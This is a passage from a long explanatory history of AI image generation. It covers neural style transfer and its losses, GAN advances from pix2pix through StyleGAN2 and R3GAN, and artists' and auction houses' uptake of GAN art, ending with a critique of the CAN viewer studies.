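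Accounts of the total differ. Akten, an artist in the sale, gives $97,600 on his page, and an article on the Gray Area site gives almost $98,000. Another article on that site, *Google's Artificial Brain Is Pumping Out Trippy—And Pricey—Art*, gives roughly $84,000.

Press coverage was inconsistent about whom to credit. Artnet News's *Google's 'Inceptionism' Art Sells Big at San Francisco Auction* described "paintings made by Google artificial intelligence" and then mentioned the eleven engineers and artists who ran the program. The program added dog-like shapes to the images, but those people chose the photograph, the network, the layer and the number of rounds, and decided which results to keep. Google closed the code repository to changes in December 2023, but DeepDream images were still being offered for sale in July 2025, when Sotheby's listed *DeepDream Classic 00*, which Mordvintsev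 made in 2024, at an estimate of $5,000 to $7,000.

### Neural style transfer: the content loss

DeepDream gave users little control over what appeared. In August 2015, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge published *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, which used a frozen network to copy the look of a chosen painting. Their main example showed the riverfront in Tübingen, Germany, where they worked, in the styles of Turner's *The Shipwreck of the Minotaur*, van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, Munch's *The Scream* and works by Picasso and Kandinsky.

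The original neural style transfer program takes a photograph and a painting and generates a third image. It starts with random noise and changes the pixels step by step so that the image resembles the photograph in content and the painting in style. It measures both kinds of resemblance using the activations of VGG-19, an object-recognition network with 16 convolutional layers in five blocks.

To compare the image with the photograph, let F_ij be the activation of filter i at position j for the generated image, and P_ij the same activation for the photograph. The content loss is

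L_content = ½ Σ (F_ij − P_ij)².

The content loss is small when each filter responds in the same places in the photograph and the generated image. To choose the layer for this comparison, Gatys and colleagues tried to rebuild a photograph from the activations of one layer at a time. The low layers reproduced the photograph almost perfectly, which would leave no room for repainting. The higher layers kept the objects and their arrangement but lost the exact pixels. The team therefore computed the content loss at conv4_2, the second convolutional layer of the fourth block.

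### The Gram matrix

For the painting, Gatys and colleagues needed a description of its look that ignored what it depicts. They used one that they had designed for textures. For each pair of filters in a layer, it records how strongly the two respond at the same places:

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik × F_jk,

where k runs over all positions. The table of these numbers is the Gram matrix.

Take two filters, one for yellow and one for swirls, and an image with four positions. If both filters have activations (1, 0, 1, 0), they fire together, and the entry for the pair is

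1×1 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 0×0 = 2.

If the yellow filter has (1, 0, 1, 0) and the swirl filter (0, 1, 0, 1), they fire apart, and the entry is

1×0 + 0×1 + 1×0 + 0×1 = 0.

Multiplying each filter by itself gives 2 for both images, so they contain the same amount of yellow and the same amount of swirl. The entry for the pair of filters differs between an image with yellow swirls and one with yellow patches next to swirls of another colour.

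Reordering the four positions doesn't change either product. The filters that fire together might become (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and their product is still 2. The same reordering turns the filters that fire at different positions into (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 0, 0), and their product is still 0. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the Gram matrix stays the same however the positions are shuffled. It can record that yellow goes with swirls but not that the swirls are in the sky, which is why the method captures texture and loses layout.

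Some local arrangement survives, because each activation summarises a patch of the image, and the patches are larger in deeper layers. Gatys and colleagues computed Gram matrices at five layers, conv1_1, conv2_1, conv3_1, conv4_1 and conv5_1. With conv1_1 alone, the program copied only small-scale structure, while with all five layers it also copied larger forms, and the pictures looked smoother and usually more attractive.

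The style loss compares the Gram matrix G of the generated image with the Gram matrix A of the painting. For a layer with N filters and M positions, the loss is

E = Σ (G_ij − A_ij)² / (4N²M²).

Suppose that the filters fire together in the painting and apart in the generated image. Two of the four entries then differ by 2, so the sum is 8. With N = 2 and M = 4 the divisor is 256, and E is about 0.03. The full style loss adds up E over the five layers, each with a weight of ⅕, and the program minimises

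L_total = α × L_content + β × L_style.

Gatys and colleagues set α/β, the ratio of content weight to style weight, to 0.001 or 0.0001. The photograph still matters at these small ratios because the style loss is divided by 4N²M², a large number, and the content loss is not, which puts the two losses on very different scales. A higher ratio keeps the photograph recognisable but the style weak, while a very low one produces a sheet of the painting's texture with hardly a trace of the photograph.

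### Is it style?

Gatys and colleagues wrote that their work offered "a path forward" to understanding how humans create and perceive art, and proposed that cells in the visual cortex might compute similar correlations. The paper's evidence for these large claims was a set of striking pictures, with no tests on viewers or brains. They conceded that content and style cannot be completely separated, since usually no image matches both targets perfectly.

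Nikulin and Novak (2016), two students at the École normale supérieure de Cachan, found in *Exploring the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style* that neural style transfer works remarkably well when the style image is repetitive and uniform, as with abstract art and patterns. It works poorly on Renaissance, Baroque and Realist paintings, because their dramatic lighting and exaggerated faces belong to particular parts of the picture, while the Gram matrix averages over the whole image. Snow also changes the ground and the sky differently, so they had only limited success turning summer photographs into winter ones.

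The result also depends on the network and the starting image. Nikulin and Novak got much worse pictures from GoogLeNet than from VGG-19, and they blamed GoogLeNet's first layer, which compresses the image heavily and loses fine detail. When they started from the painting instead of from noise, objects in the painting appeared in the result. Starting from the photograph worked best for most purposes.

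In a follow-up, *Improving the Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Novak and Nikulin (2016) traced some stray textures to zeros in the Gram matrix. A zero can mean that two filters fire in different places, that one of them never fires, or that neither does. Novak and Nikulin therefore subtracted 1 from every activation before computing the matrix. In the example with four positions, filters that fire in different places still give 0, but a pair in which one filter never fires now gives 2, and a pair in which neither fires gives 4. They reported better pictures for most styles, judging only by eye.

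"Texture transfer" would therefore be a more accurate name. In his 1910 nude, one of the paintings Gatys and colleagues used, Picasso breaks up the body itself, which is a decision about how to depict a subject. The program leaves the houses of Tübingen where the photograph has them and fills them with facets and muted colours. Palette and brushwork are still a real part of what people recognise as a painter's style, and for van Gogh they may be most of it, which helps explain why the method looked so convincing with *The Starry Night*.

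### One network per style, then one for all

The original program was slow because every picture needed hundreds of passes through VGG. In March 2016 two groups avoided this by doing the optimization in advance, during training. Johnson, Alahi and Li (2016), in *Perceptual Losses for Real-Time Style Transfer and Super-Resolution*, trained a second network that repaints a photograph in one pass. A frozen VGG-16 is used to compute essentially the same loss as in the Tübingen program, but the gradients adjust the second network's weights instead of the pixels. Training on 80,000 photographs took about four hours on one graphics card. Ulyanov, Lebedev and colleagues (2016), in *Texture Networks*, used much the same approach and reported running hundreds of times faster than the original.

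Johnson and colleagues' network repainted a picture 512 pixels square in 0.05 seconds, fast enough for video at 20 frames a second. The slow method took 54.85 seconds for 500 steps. The faster method lost some quality. On 50 photographs repainted after a Picasso, its loss was about what the slow method reaches after 50 to 100 steps. They also noticed that people and cats' faces stayed recognisable while backgrounds warped. They attributed this to the loss being based on VGG, which had learned to recognise people and animals.

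Their loss was also useful for enlarging small photographs. They trained a network to do this once with a loss on pixels and once with a loss on VGG activations. The activation loss gave sharper edges and finer detail, such as eyelashes, but also a faint cross-hatch pattern. A pixel loss treats a picture shifted by one pixel as very different from the original, while a loss on activations tolerates such small shifts. The pixel loss also has the weakness that made the images from variational autoencoders blurry.

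Every new style still required a new network. A team led by Vincent Dumoulin put 32 styles into one network, and Chen and Schmidt handled any style with a slower method that swaps patches. *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (Huang and Belongie, 2017) presented a simpler way to handle any style. It built on instance normalisation, a layer that rescales each filter's activations within a single image to a standard mean and spread. This layer had greatly improved the fast networks, and Ulyanov's team thought it worked by removing differences in contrast.

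Huang and Belongie tested that explanation. They evened out the contrast of all the training photographs beforehand, and the layer still helped as much as before. When they instead converted all the photographs to one style beforehand, most of the benefit disappeared. They concluded that the layer removes style, and that the mean and spread of each filter's activations carry much of it. Their adaptive version then puts in the painting's values:

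AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) × (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y),

where x holds one filter's activations for the photograph, y holds the same filter's activations for the painting, μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation. If x is (1, 3, 1, 3), its mean is 2 and its standard deviation 1. If the painting has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, the result is (3, 7, 3, 7). The filter still responds most strongly in the same places, so the layout of the photograph survives, but the strength of the response now matches the painting.

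The rest of the system is an autoencoder. Its encoder, the early layers of VGG-19, stays fixed during training and turns both pictures into activations. The formula combines these, and a decoder trained on about 80,000 photographs and 80,000 paintings turns the result back into an image. Without retraining the system, a user can set the strength of the effect by blending the original and adjusted activations, average the styles of several paintings, or give different regions different styles.

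Huang and Belongie compared the speeds of the methods on one graphics card:

| Method | Seconds, 256-pixel image | Seconds, 512-pixel image | Styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatys and colleagues, 500 steps | 14.17 | 46.75 | any |
| Chen and Schmidt | 0.171 | 3.214 | any |
| *Improved Texture Networks* (2017) | 0.011 | 0.038 | 1 |
| Dumoulin and colleagues | 0.011 | 0.038 | 32 |
| Huang and Belongie | 0.018 | 0.065 | any |

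These times exclude the analysis of the painting; including it raises Huang and Belongie's time from 0.065 to 0.098 seconds. Huang and Belongie acknowledged that some of their pictures looked slightly worse than those made by the slow method and the single-style networks, and described a three-way trade-off between speed, flexibility and quality.

Their formula keeps even less information about a painting than the Gram matrix does. In the example of yellow and swirls, each filter has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of ½ whether the two fire together or apart, so the formula gives the same values for both images at that layer. The results were still good, which suggests that a viewer's impression of style depends largely on how much of each texture a picture contains. StyleGAN, a GAN that made photographic faces from 2018 on, reused their layer.

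### From apps to prompts

A website and a phone app let the public use style transfer without writing code or understanding neural networks. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, together with Łukasz Kidziński and Michał Warchoł, opened the website, DeepArt, on 1 October 2015. A visitor uploaded a photograph, chose a picture for the style, and received a version of the photograph in that style. According to press reports at the time, each picture took about an hour. The app, Prisma, used similar technology. It came out in 2016 and had 10 million downloads on Apple devices by late July, when its Android version was released. By November its filters worked on live video on Facebook. For many people, a selfie in the style of a famous painting was probably the first AI picture they made. DeepArt went offline in or after August 2022.

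Style transfer has since become one function of larger image generators. In *Style Transfer*, Zhang and Tang (2025) reviewed more than 500 papers and traced the field from Gram matrices through fast networks to diffusion models, which can work at resolutions up to 4K. Users can now also describe a style in words, which began with CLIP, a 2021 model that matches pictures with text. Content and style still conflict in the new systems. Diffusion models add randomness at every step, and Zhang and Tang list keeping the content intact under a strong style among these models' main difficulties.

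## 2016–2019: GANs reach photographic quality

In 2015, GANs generated images of bedrooms and faces 64 pixels wide, and users had little control over the result. By 2019, GANs were producing faces 1,024 pixels wide with believable skin, hair and glasses. The first advances came from tasks where the generator starts from an existing picture instead of random numbers.

### pix2pix: learning from pairs

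Many graphics tasks turn one picture into another, such as colouring a black-and-white photograph or drawing an aerial view from a street map. Researchers usually built a separate method for each task. *Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks* (Isola, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) used a single method for all of them. Its system, pix2pix, is a conditional GAN whose label is a whole picture. It learns from pairs, such as an outline drawing of a shoe and a photograph of the same shoe. The generator turns the drawing into a picture. The discriminator receives the drawing with either the real photograph or the generated picture, and classifies the pair as real or generated.

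The generator minimises the usual adversarial loss plus a pixel term:

loss = adversarial loss + 100 × average of |y − G(x)|

The pixel term alone gives blurry pictures, much as squared error did in variational autoencoders, but it gets the large shapes roughly right. Because the discriminator then only had to check fine detail, Isola and colleagues applied it to patches of 70 by 70 pixels and averaged the scores.

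"Image-to-Image Translation with Conditional Adversarial Networks" compared discriminators that judged patches of different sizes, using street scenes generated from label maps, which mark each pixel as road, car, tree and so on. A separate recognition network labelled the generated scenes, and the score was the share of pixels that matched the original map. The score was 66% with 70-pixel patches, 65% with 16-pixel patches and 42% with a discriminator that judged the whole picture. Real photographs scored 80%. The 16-pixel patches left visible tiles in the images.

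The generator also has shortcuts between its early and late layers, so outlines in the drawing can pass straight to the output. Removing them in a separate run lowered the score from 55% to 29%. Giving the discriminator the input also mattered. When Isola and colleagues withheld the label map from it and dropped the pixel term, the generator produced nearly the same street for every map.

The method needed little data. Isola and colleagues trained a model on 400 pictures to draw building fronts, in under two hours on one graphics card. Online workers who saw a real and a generated aerial photograph for one second each mistook the generated one for the real one in 18.9% of trials. Guessing would give 50%, and a model trained on the pixel term alone fooled workers in 0.8% of trials. At colouring photographs, pix2pix fooled workers 22.5% of the time, compared with 27.8% for a method built for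 that task. It also gave almost the same output each time for a given input, because the generator learned to ignore the random numbers.

Isola and colleagues released the code for pix2pix, and artists and hobbyists used it for projects such as Christopher Hesse's #edges2cats, which turns line drawings into pictures of cats. *A survey on GANs for computer vision* (2022) counts pix2pix among the most popular network designs of the decade.

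### CycleGAN: learning without pairs

Many image-translation tasks have no matched pairs of images to learn from. Monet, for example, left no colour photographs of the scenes he painted, and horse photographs have no matching zebra photographs. In *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) trained models on two unmatched collections of images, such as 939 photographs of horses and 1,177 of zebras.

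One generator, G, turns horses into zebras, and a discriminator compares the results with real zebra photographs. This is not enough, because the discriminator checks only that the output looks like a zebra. G could return a zebra in a different pose and a different field. CycleGAN therefore has a second generator, F, which turns zebras into horses and has its own discriminator, and it adds the cycle-consistency loss:

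L_cyc = average of |F(G(x)) − x| + average of |G(F(y)) − y|

Here x is a horse photograph and y is a zebra photograph. Converting a horse photograph to a zebra photograph and back should reproduce the original. If G discards the pose or the background, F cannot easily restore them, and the loss rises. The full objective is the sum of the two adversarial losses and 10 times L_cyc.

The cycle loss allows some wrong translations, because G can make a change that F reliably undoes. When Zhu and colleagues turned Monet's paintings into photographs, daytime scenes often came out as sunsets. They corrected this by adding a term that penalises a generator for altering a picture already in its target collection. On street scenes, the system sometimes swapped the labels for trees and buildings, and they thought only some added labelling could resolve such cases.

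CycleGAN learned Monet's style from 1,073 paintings and a collection of landscape photographs. It learns what a painter's works have in common, whereas neural style transfer copies the textures of one chosen painting. The same training also teaches it to translate paintings into photographs.

Online workers mistook CycleGAN's generated aerial photographs for real ones in 26.8% of trials, against 2.1% or less for four other methods that learned without paired examples. Zhu and colleagues also tested the system without its cycle loss on turning street photographs into label maps. The generator then produced the same label map for every photograph, yet it still got 53% of pixels right, against 58% for the full system. Accuracy averaged over the classes, which gives rare objects as much weight as road, was 11% without the cycle loss and 22% with it.

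CycleGAN changed colour and texture well but shape badly. When used to turn dogs into cats, it barely altered them. It also failed on a photograph of a person riding a horse, because its training photographs had no riders. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the horses and zebras in the paper are among the more successful results. According to *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), the cycle loss prompted several later methods for translating between unpaired collections of images.

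### Growing the networks from 4 pixels to 1,024

In both systems, the input picture supplies the layout. Generating a large picture from random numbers alone was harder. At high resolution, the discriminator can more easily tell fakes from real pictures, which makes its gradients less useful to the generator. Large pictures also take up so much of a graphics card's memory that only small batches fit.

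In October 2017 Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), mostly at the chip company Nvidia, published a solution in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*. Training starts with two small networks that handle pictures of 4 by 4 pixels. After the discriminator has seen 800,000 real photographs, shrunk to that size, the program adds layers to both networks that double the width and height. It blends them in over the next 800,000 photographs:

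output = (1 − α) × enlarged old picture + α × picture from the new layers,

with α rising steadily from 0 to 1. The networks then train on another 800,000 photographs before the next doubling, and eight doublings lead to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. LAPGAN had also worked from coarse to fine in 2015, but with a separate GAN at each size. Here there is one GAN, and all its layers keep learning throughout.

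Growing the networks speeds up training because much of it uses small pictures. The growing networks processed 6.4 million photographs in 96 hours, and Karras and colleagues estimated that full-sized networks would have taken about 520 hours. The pictures also improved. In a test on faces 128 pixels wide, growing the networks reduced the distance between small patches of generated and real pictures from 9.28 to 4.28. Cutting the batch from 64 pictures to 16, as larger pictures require, then raised the distance to 46.23.

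Several smaller changes brought the distance back down to 3.56. One simplified the minibatch features of 2016 by measuring how much each activation varies across the batch, averaging the results into a single number and passing that number to the discriminator.

Karras and colleagues prepared CelebA-HQ, a set of 30,000 celebrity photographs at full size, and trained the final model on it for four days using eight graphics cards. The faces were far more varied than those in earlier GAN pictures of that size, though the team still saw "a long way to true photorealism". For example, objects that should be straight could come out curved.

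### BigGAN and the effect of scale

ImageNet, with its 1,000 classes, was much harder for GANs than faces. The best GAN on it until then, SA-GAN, had an Inception score of 52.52 and an FID of 18.65. In September 2018, Brock, Donahue and Simonyan described an enlarged SA-GAN in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*. They trained each model on 128 to 512 cores of Google's specialised chips.

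Increasing the batch size from 256 images to 2,048 raised the Inception score from 52.52 to 76.85. Brock and colleagues suggested that a larger batch covers more kinds of images and so gives both networks better gradients. Making every layer 50% wider raised the score to 92.98. Feeding the latent code into many layers of the generator, instead of only the first, gave a modest further gain.

BigGAN's other contribution, the truncation trick, applies only after training. The latent code for a picture 128 pixels wide has 120 numbers drawn from a standard bell curve, and about a third of them lie more than 1 away from zero. With a threshold of 1, the program redraws each of those until it falls between −1 and 1. This removes extreme codes, which are rare in training and tend to give poor pictures. The resulting pictures look better on average but vary less, and with a threshold near zero every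 picture of a class looks almost the same.

Some generators produced oversaturated pictures when given truncated codes. Brock and colleagues added a penalty for similarity between filters in the same layer, which raised the share of models that worked with truncation from 16% to 60%.

The effect of truncation on the scores is large. These figures are for pictures 128 pixels wide, and BigGAN-deep is a version with four times as many layers:

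| Model and setting | Inception score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| SA-GAN | 52.52 | 18.65 |
| BigGAN-deep, no truncation | 124.5 | 5.7 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncated to match the Inception score of real photographs | 166.5 | 7.4 |
| BigGAN-deep, truncated for the highest Inception score | 253 | 25 |

BigGAN's best-known result is an Inception score of 166.5 with an FID of 7.4. Brock and colleagues chose the truncation to make the Inception score equal that of real photographs at this size, so the match does not mean that the pictures were as good as photographs. The untruncated model allows a fairer comparison with SA-GAN, and its FID is less than a third of SA-GAN's. In the last row, the model has a higher Inception score than real photographs, but that score ignores variety within a class, and the model's FID is worse than SA-GAN's.

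Scale did not make training stable. All the largest ImageNet models eventually collapsed, and Brock and colleagues used the copy saved just before. They tried a remedy known as the R1 penalty, which Lars Mescheder and colleagues had published that year:

R1 = (γ/2) × average over real images of ‖gradient of D with respect to the pixels‖²

The penalty discourages the discriminator from reacting sharply to small changes in a real image. If the discriminator's output is still sensitive to such changes once the generated images match the real ones, it pushes the generator away again, and the two networks can circle like the players in Goodfellow's toy game. With the penalty at its default strength of γ = 10, BigGAN stopped collapsing but its Inception score fell by 45%.

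The discriminator had also memorised its training photographs, classifying more than 98% of them correctly but only 50–55% of photographs it had not seen, no better than guessing. On a private Google collection of 292 million photographs, training stayed stable for hundreds of thousands of steps, so ImageNet may have been too small for networks of this size.

BigGAN drew dogs much better than crowds. ImageNet has many images of dogs, which are recognizable largely by their texture, but few of crowds, which depend on the arrangement of many parts.

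### StyleGAN: control at every layer

BigGAN's users could choose a class but had little control over the details of a picture. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) redesigned the generator in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, published in December 2018. Their design, StyleGAN, makes a picture in five steps:

1. It draws a latent code z of 512 random numbers.
2. A small network of eight layers, the mapping network, turns z into another list of 512 numbers, w.
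3. The main network starts from a fixed 4 by 4 grid of activations, which it learned in training and which is the same for every picture.
4. At each of its 18 layers, two for each size from 4 to 1,024 pixels, it computes a "style" from w: a scale and an offset for every filter. It then rescales the filter's activations to match.
5. It also adds random noise to the activations at each layer, separately for every position.

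Step 4 is the formula Huang and Belongie had used for style transfer, except that the new values come from w instead of a painting.

The mapping network helps the generator separate one feature from another. If the training photographs contain no long-haired men, no part of the bell curve of z can represent them, because the discriminator would reject the resulting pictures. The space of z has to warp to close the gap, which tangles the directions for hair length and sex together. The mapping network's output, w, doesn't have to follow a fixed bell curve, so the network can undo much of the warping.

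Karras and colleagues tested how well a flat boundary could split the codes by each of 40 attributes, such as male or female. A perfect score was 1, and the older design's z codes scored 10.78, while StyleGAN's w codes scored 3.79.

Each style affects only one layer before the next one overrides it, so a user can take some styles from one face and the rest from another, a technique called style mixing. Styles in the layers with resolutions of 4×4 to 8×8 pixels control the pose, face shape, general hairstyle and any glasses. Those at 16×16 to 32×32 control smaller facial features and whether the eyes are open, and those in the finer layers mainly control the colours. In a model trained on bedrooms, the coarse styles determine the camera's viewpoint and the middle ones determine the furniture.

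The noise decides details such as where individual hairs fall. Without it, the pictures looked smooth and "painterly".

StyleGAN's faces came from a new dataset, Flickr-Faces-HQ or FFHQ, with 70,000 photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. It covered a wider range of ages, ethnicities and backgrounds than CelebA-HQ, although Karras and colleagues noted that it inherits the biases of the website. They measured FID on this set as they added each change:

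| Change, added to the ones above | FID on FFHQ |
|---|---|
| Progressive growing, as in 2017 | 8.04 |
| Longer training, smoother resizing, tuned settings | 5.25 |
| Mapping network and styles | 4.85 |
| Fixed starting grid instead of the latent code | 4.88 |
| Noise at each layer | 4.42 |
| Style mixing during training | 4.40 |

About three quarters of the drop came from the tuning in the second row, which included a switch to the R1 penalty. The style-based design accounted for the rest, from 5.25 to 4.40. Its larger contribution was control over the generated images, which FID does not measure.

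### Droplets and stuck teeth

Most StyleGAN pictures contained a small blob that looked like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019) traced the blobs to the way StyleGAN rescaled each filter's activations separately. This erased how strong the activations were relative to those of other filters, and the blobs were the generator's way around that.

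Consider a filter with 100 activations, half of them +1 and half −1, so that their standard deviation is 1. If a single activation changes to 50, the standard deviation rises to about 5, and rescaling shrinks the differences between the other 99 to about a fifth. By placing a spike in one spot, the generator could therefore set the strength of the signal everywhere else, and the spike appeared in the picture as a droplet. StyleGAN2, the new version, adjusts the weights w of each filter instead:

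new w = s × w / √( sum of (s × w)² ),

where s is the scale from the style for each incoming set of activations. The formula divides by the strength that the output should have on average, not by the strength it actually has, so a spike no longer helps. The droplets disappeared.

The other fault was that when a generated face turned, its teeth stayed lined up with the camera. Karras and colleagues blamed progressive growing, in which the layers for each resolution temporarily produced the final output and so learned too much fine detail. They replaced it with a generator that makes an image at every resolution and adds the images together. The new network still concentrated on low resolutions first, but no layers had to be added during training.

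This design also showed that the old pictures were effectively sharpened 512-pixel images, so the team doubled the number of filters in the high-resolution layers. FID on FFHQ fell from 4.40 to 2.84, mostly because of the new design without growing and the larger networks. Fixing the droplets had hardly changed the score, even though they were easy to see. The whole project used the equivalent of about 51 years of computing on a single graphics card, while training the final face model took nine days on eight cards.

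### The limits, and GANs since 2019

StyleGAN2's faces benefited from tens of thousands of training photographs, all aligned and cropped in the same way. The model scored worse on cats, which vary more in pose, distance and background, with an FID of 6.93 even at 256 pixels. BigGAN covered 1,000 kinds of subject, but less convincingly, and its training collapsed. None of these systems could generate an image from a written description. Users could choose a class from a fixed list, supply a picture or mix styles, but adding a new subject required a new collection of pictures and more training.

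Diffusion models overtook GANs in 2021, but GANs kept the advantage of making a picture in a single pass through the network, and researchers continued to develop them. GigaGAN, for example, generated pictures from text in 2023.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, argued that the instability came from the loss and not from GANs as such. An ordinary discriminator only has to separate real images from generated ones, so the generator can succeed by moving all its images just past one boundary, even if they are nearly identical. Their model, R3GAN, scores each generated image relative to a real one:

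V = average of f( D(G(z)) − D(x) ), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t)),

where D is now a raw score instead of a probability. The generator lowers V and the discriminator raises it. The real images no longer share a single boundary, so the generator gains little by ignoring some of them. R3GAN also applies the R1 penalty to generated images as well as real ones.

The new loss was tested on a set of digit pictures with 1,000 equally common kinds. Training broke down with the penalty on real images alone. With penalties on both real and generated images, a GAN using the new loss generated all 1,000 kinds, while one using an ordinary GAN loss generated 693. DCGAN had generated 99.

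Huang and colleagues then removed StyleGAN2's special features, including the mapping network, the styles and the noise, and rebuilt the networks with more recent layer designs. On FFHQ at 256 pixels, the resulting model, R3GAN, had an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2 and 4.98 for a diffusion model that needed 200 passes per picture. Some other GANs have lower FIDs, but their discriminators use a network trained on ImageNet, as FID does, which may make their scores look better than they should. Removing the styles removed the control they gave. Huang and colleagues had not tried R3GAN on text prompts or on ImageNet pictures larger than 64 pixels, so their results do not show that a GAN can match the large text-to-image systems.

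GANs remain in use where data are scarce. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) used R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos, citing its stability. Some diffusion systems also use adversarial training. The autoencoder in Stable Diffusion, a 2022 text-to-image model, was trained partly with a discriminator that classifies image patches, like the one in pix2pix. A hybrid called DDGAN uses a discriminator to train a diffusion model that takes a few large steps instead of many small ones. In Huang and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, it reached an FID of 3.75 in 4 steps, while a standard diffusion model took 1,000 steps to reach 3.21.

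## 2016–2019: artists and the art market take up GANs

The researchers who built these GANs published most of their code, and artists soon trained the networks on their own choice of pictures. In Bailey's *The AI Art at Christie's Is Not What You Think* (2018), the artist and programmer Robbie Barrat says that a person doing such work chooses the dataset, designs the network, trains it and picks from the results. Artists could skip the design step by downloading a published network. Picking could take a long time, because a trained generator can make an unlimited number of pictures. The German artist Mario Klingemann told Vincent (2019), in *A never-ending stream of AI art goes up for auction*, that the tricky part was knowing what to do with them all.

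### Tulips, portraits and crossbred images

Anna Ridler, a British artist, put much of her effort into her dataset. According to NVIDIA's *Anna Ridler*, she spent three months in Utrecht, about one tulip season, and took 10,000 photographs of tulips. She told *It's Nice That* she stopped only because the season ended. She printed the photographs and labelled each flower's colour, size and shape by hand, which later gave her more control over what the GAN produced.

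Anna Ridler's video *Mosaic Virus* (2018, with a three-screen version in 2019) shows generated tulips whose petals become more striped as the price of bitcoin rises and fade to a single colour as it falls. The title refers to the disease that caused the stripes on the most expensive flowers of the Dutch tulip mania in the 1630s, and in her notes on *Mosaic Virus 2019* Ridler compares that bubble with speculation in cryptocurrencies. She also connects the work to mode collapse, because a GAN, like a market, can seem to improve steadily and then fail suddenly. Researchers use the term more narrowly, for a loss of variety in a GAN's output.

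Klingemann's *Memories of Passersby I* (2018) shows images that nobody selects after they are generated. A computer in a wooden cabinet runs several GANs, which produce an endless series of invented faces on two screens. Klingemann trained the networks on thousands of portraits from the 17th to 19th centuries and built an app, similar to the dating app Tinder, to teach them his taste. Sotheby's called the installation "fully autonomous" in its catalogue, but Klingemann had made his selections beforehand by choosing the portraits and showing the networks which faces he liked.

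In late 2018, the American artist and programmer Joel Simon opened Ganbreeder, a website that let the public search for images made with BigGAN. A visitor picked a picture, and the site made variations of it by slightly changing its latent code and its mix of ImageNet classes, so a picture could be part dog and part teapot. Visitors could also cross two pictures by blending their latent codes and class mixes, much as Karl Sims had crossed formulas. Simon renamed the site Artbreeder in 2019.

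### A network that avoids known styles

These artists worked with networks built to imitate their training pictures. Elgammal, Liu and colleagues (2017) argued in *CAN* that such a network can't be creative, because a generator that fooled its discriminator perfectly would only make pictures that look like existing art. Their alternative, the Creative Adversarial Network (CAN), came out of Ahmed Elgammal's laboratory at Rutgers University in June 2017. It draws on the psychologist Colin Martindale, who held that artists have to keep making their work slightly more novel because audiences get used to what they see, but that too much novelty puts people off.

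The CAN discriminator has two outputs. One estimates whether a picture is a real painting, as in any GAN, and the other estimates which style it belongs to. Elgammal and colleagues trained it on 75,753 paintings in 25 styles from the website WikiArt, from 13,060 Impressionist works down to 98 action paintings. The generator, an enlarged DCGAN that makes pictures 256 pixels wide, has to pass as real art and also minimise an added term:

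L_style = −Σ_k [ (1/K) log p_k + (1 − 1/K) log(1 − p_k) ]

Here K is the number of styles, 25, and p_k is the probability that the discriminator gives to style k. The term is smallest, about 4.2, when every style gets the same probability, 1/25. It rises to about 7.6 if the discriminator gives one style 90% and spreads the rest evenly, and to about 11.9 at 99%. The generator's loss is therefore lowest for pictures that pass as paintings but fit no single style.

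CAN's pictures were mostly abstract, with no recognisable figures. The added term seems to be the cause, because a version that learned the styles without it produced hazy portraits, landscapes and religious scenes. A simple explanation is that the term penalises pictures that suit some styles much better than others, as a recognisable portrait does. Elgammal suggested in *Obvious and the interface between art and artificial intelligence*, published by Christie's, that the algorithm had "grasped that art progresses in a certain trajectory" towards abstraction, but the network learned from style names, not dates.

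### The viewer tests

Elgammal and colleagues then asked people whether an artist or a computer had made each picture. The first test used 18 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and collected ten answers per picture. In the second, workers rated each picture for liking, novelty, surprise, ambiguity and complexity before answering the same question. The table gives the share of answers that were "artist".

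| Pictures | Question asked first | Question asked last |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Abstract Expressionist paintings | 85% | 85% |
| 125 CAN pictures | 53% | 75% |
| DCGAN pictures (64 pixels wide in the first test, 256 in the second) | 35% | 65% |
| 25 works from the Art Basel 2016 fair | 41% | 48% |

In a third test, 21 people rated how intentional, structured, communicative and inspiring the pictures seemed. The researchers expected the human works to score higher, but CAN scored highest on all four questions, with 3.3 out of 5 for intentionality against 2.8 for the Abstract Expressionists and 2.5 for Art Basel. Only the fourth test isolated the effect of the added term. Art history students compared CAN with the version that lacked the term and showed a modest preference for CAN, finding its picture more novel in 59% of pairs and more appealing in 60%.

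The paper's evidence is too thin to support its conclusion that people "could not distinguish" CAN's pictures from contemporary art shown at top fairs. Eighteen people represent the public poorly, and a few unusual judges among them could change every figure in the first column. Answers about the Art Basel works also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 29 points. With only 25 works, the margin on their 41% is about 12 points either way, which is as large as CAN's lead over them. The 27-point lead in the second test is too large to explain this way, but the same CAN pictures gained 22 points between the two tests, so how the researchers asked the question mattered more than the choice between CAN and DCGAN.

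The choice of human works is a bigger problem. Elgammal and colleagues drew the Art Basel set at random only after excluding works with clear figures or obvious brushstrokes, which might have given the human artist away. This made the comparison more even, since CAN's pictures had no figures, but it also removed clues that viewers would normally use. The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence about the art at the fair. The set wasn't especially contemporary either, since six of the 25 works dated from before 1990, including two from 1956 by the sculptor David Smith. The tests do support the narrower claim that online workers, viewing the pictures on a screen, often took CAN's for human work, and did so more often than they did with a filtered set of mostly abstract human art. The researchers left open whether viewers were simply biased towards older styles.

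### Telling AI art from human art in 2025 and 2026

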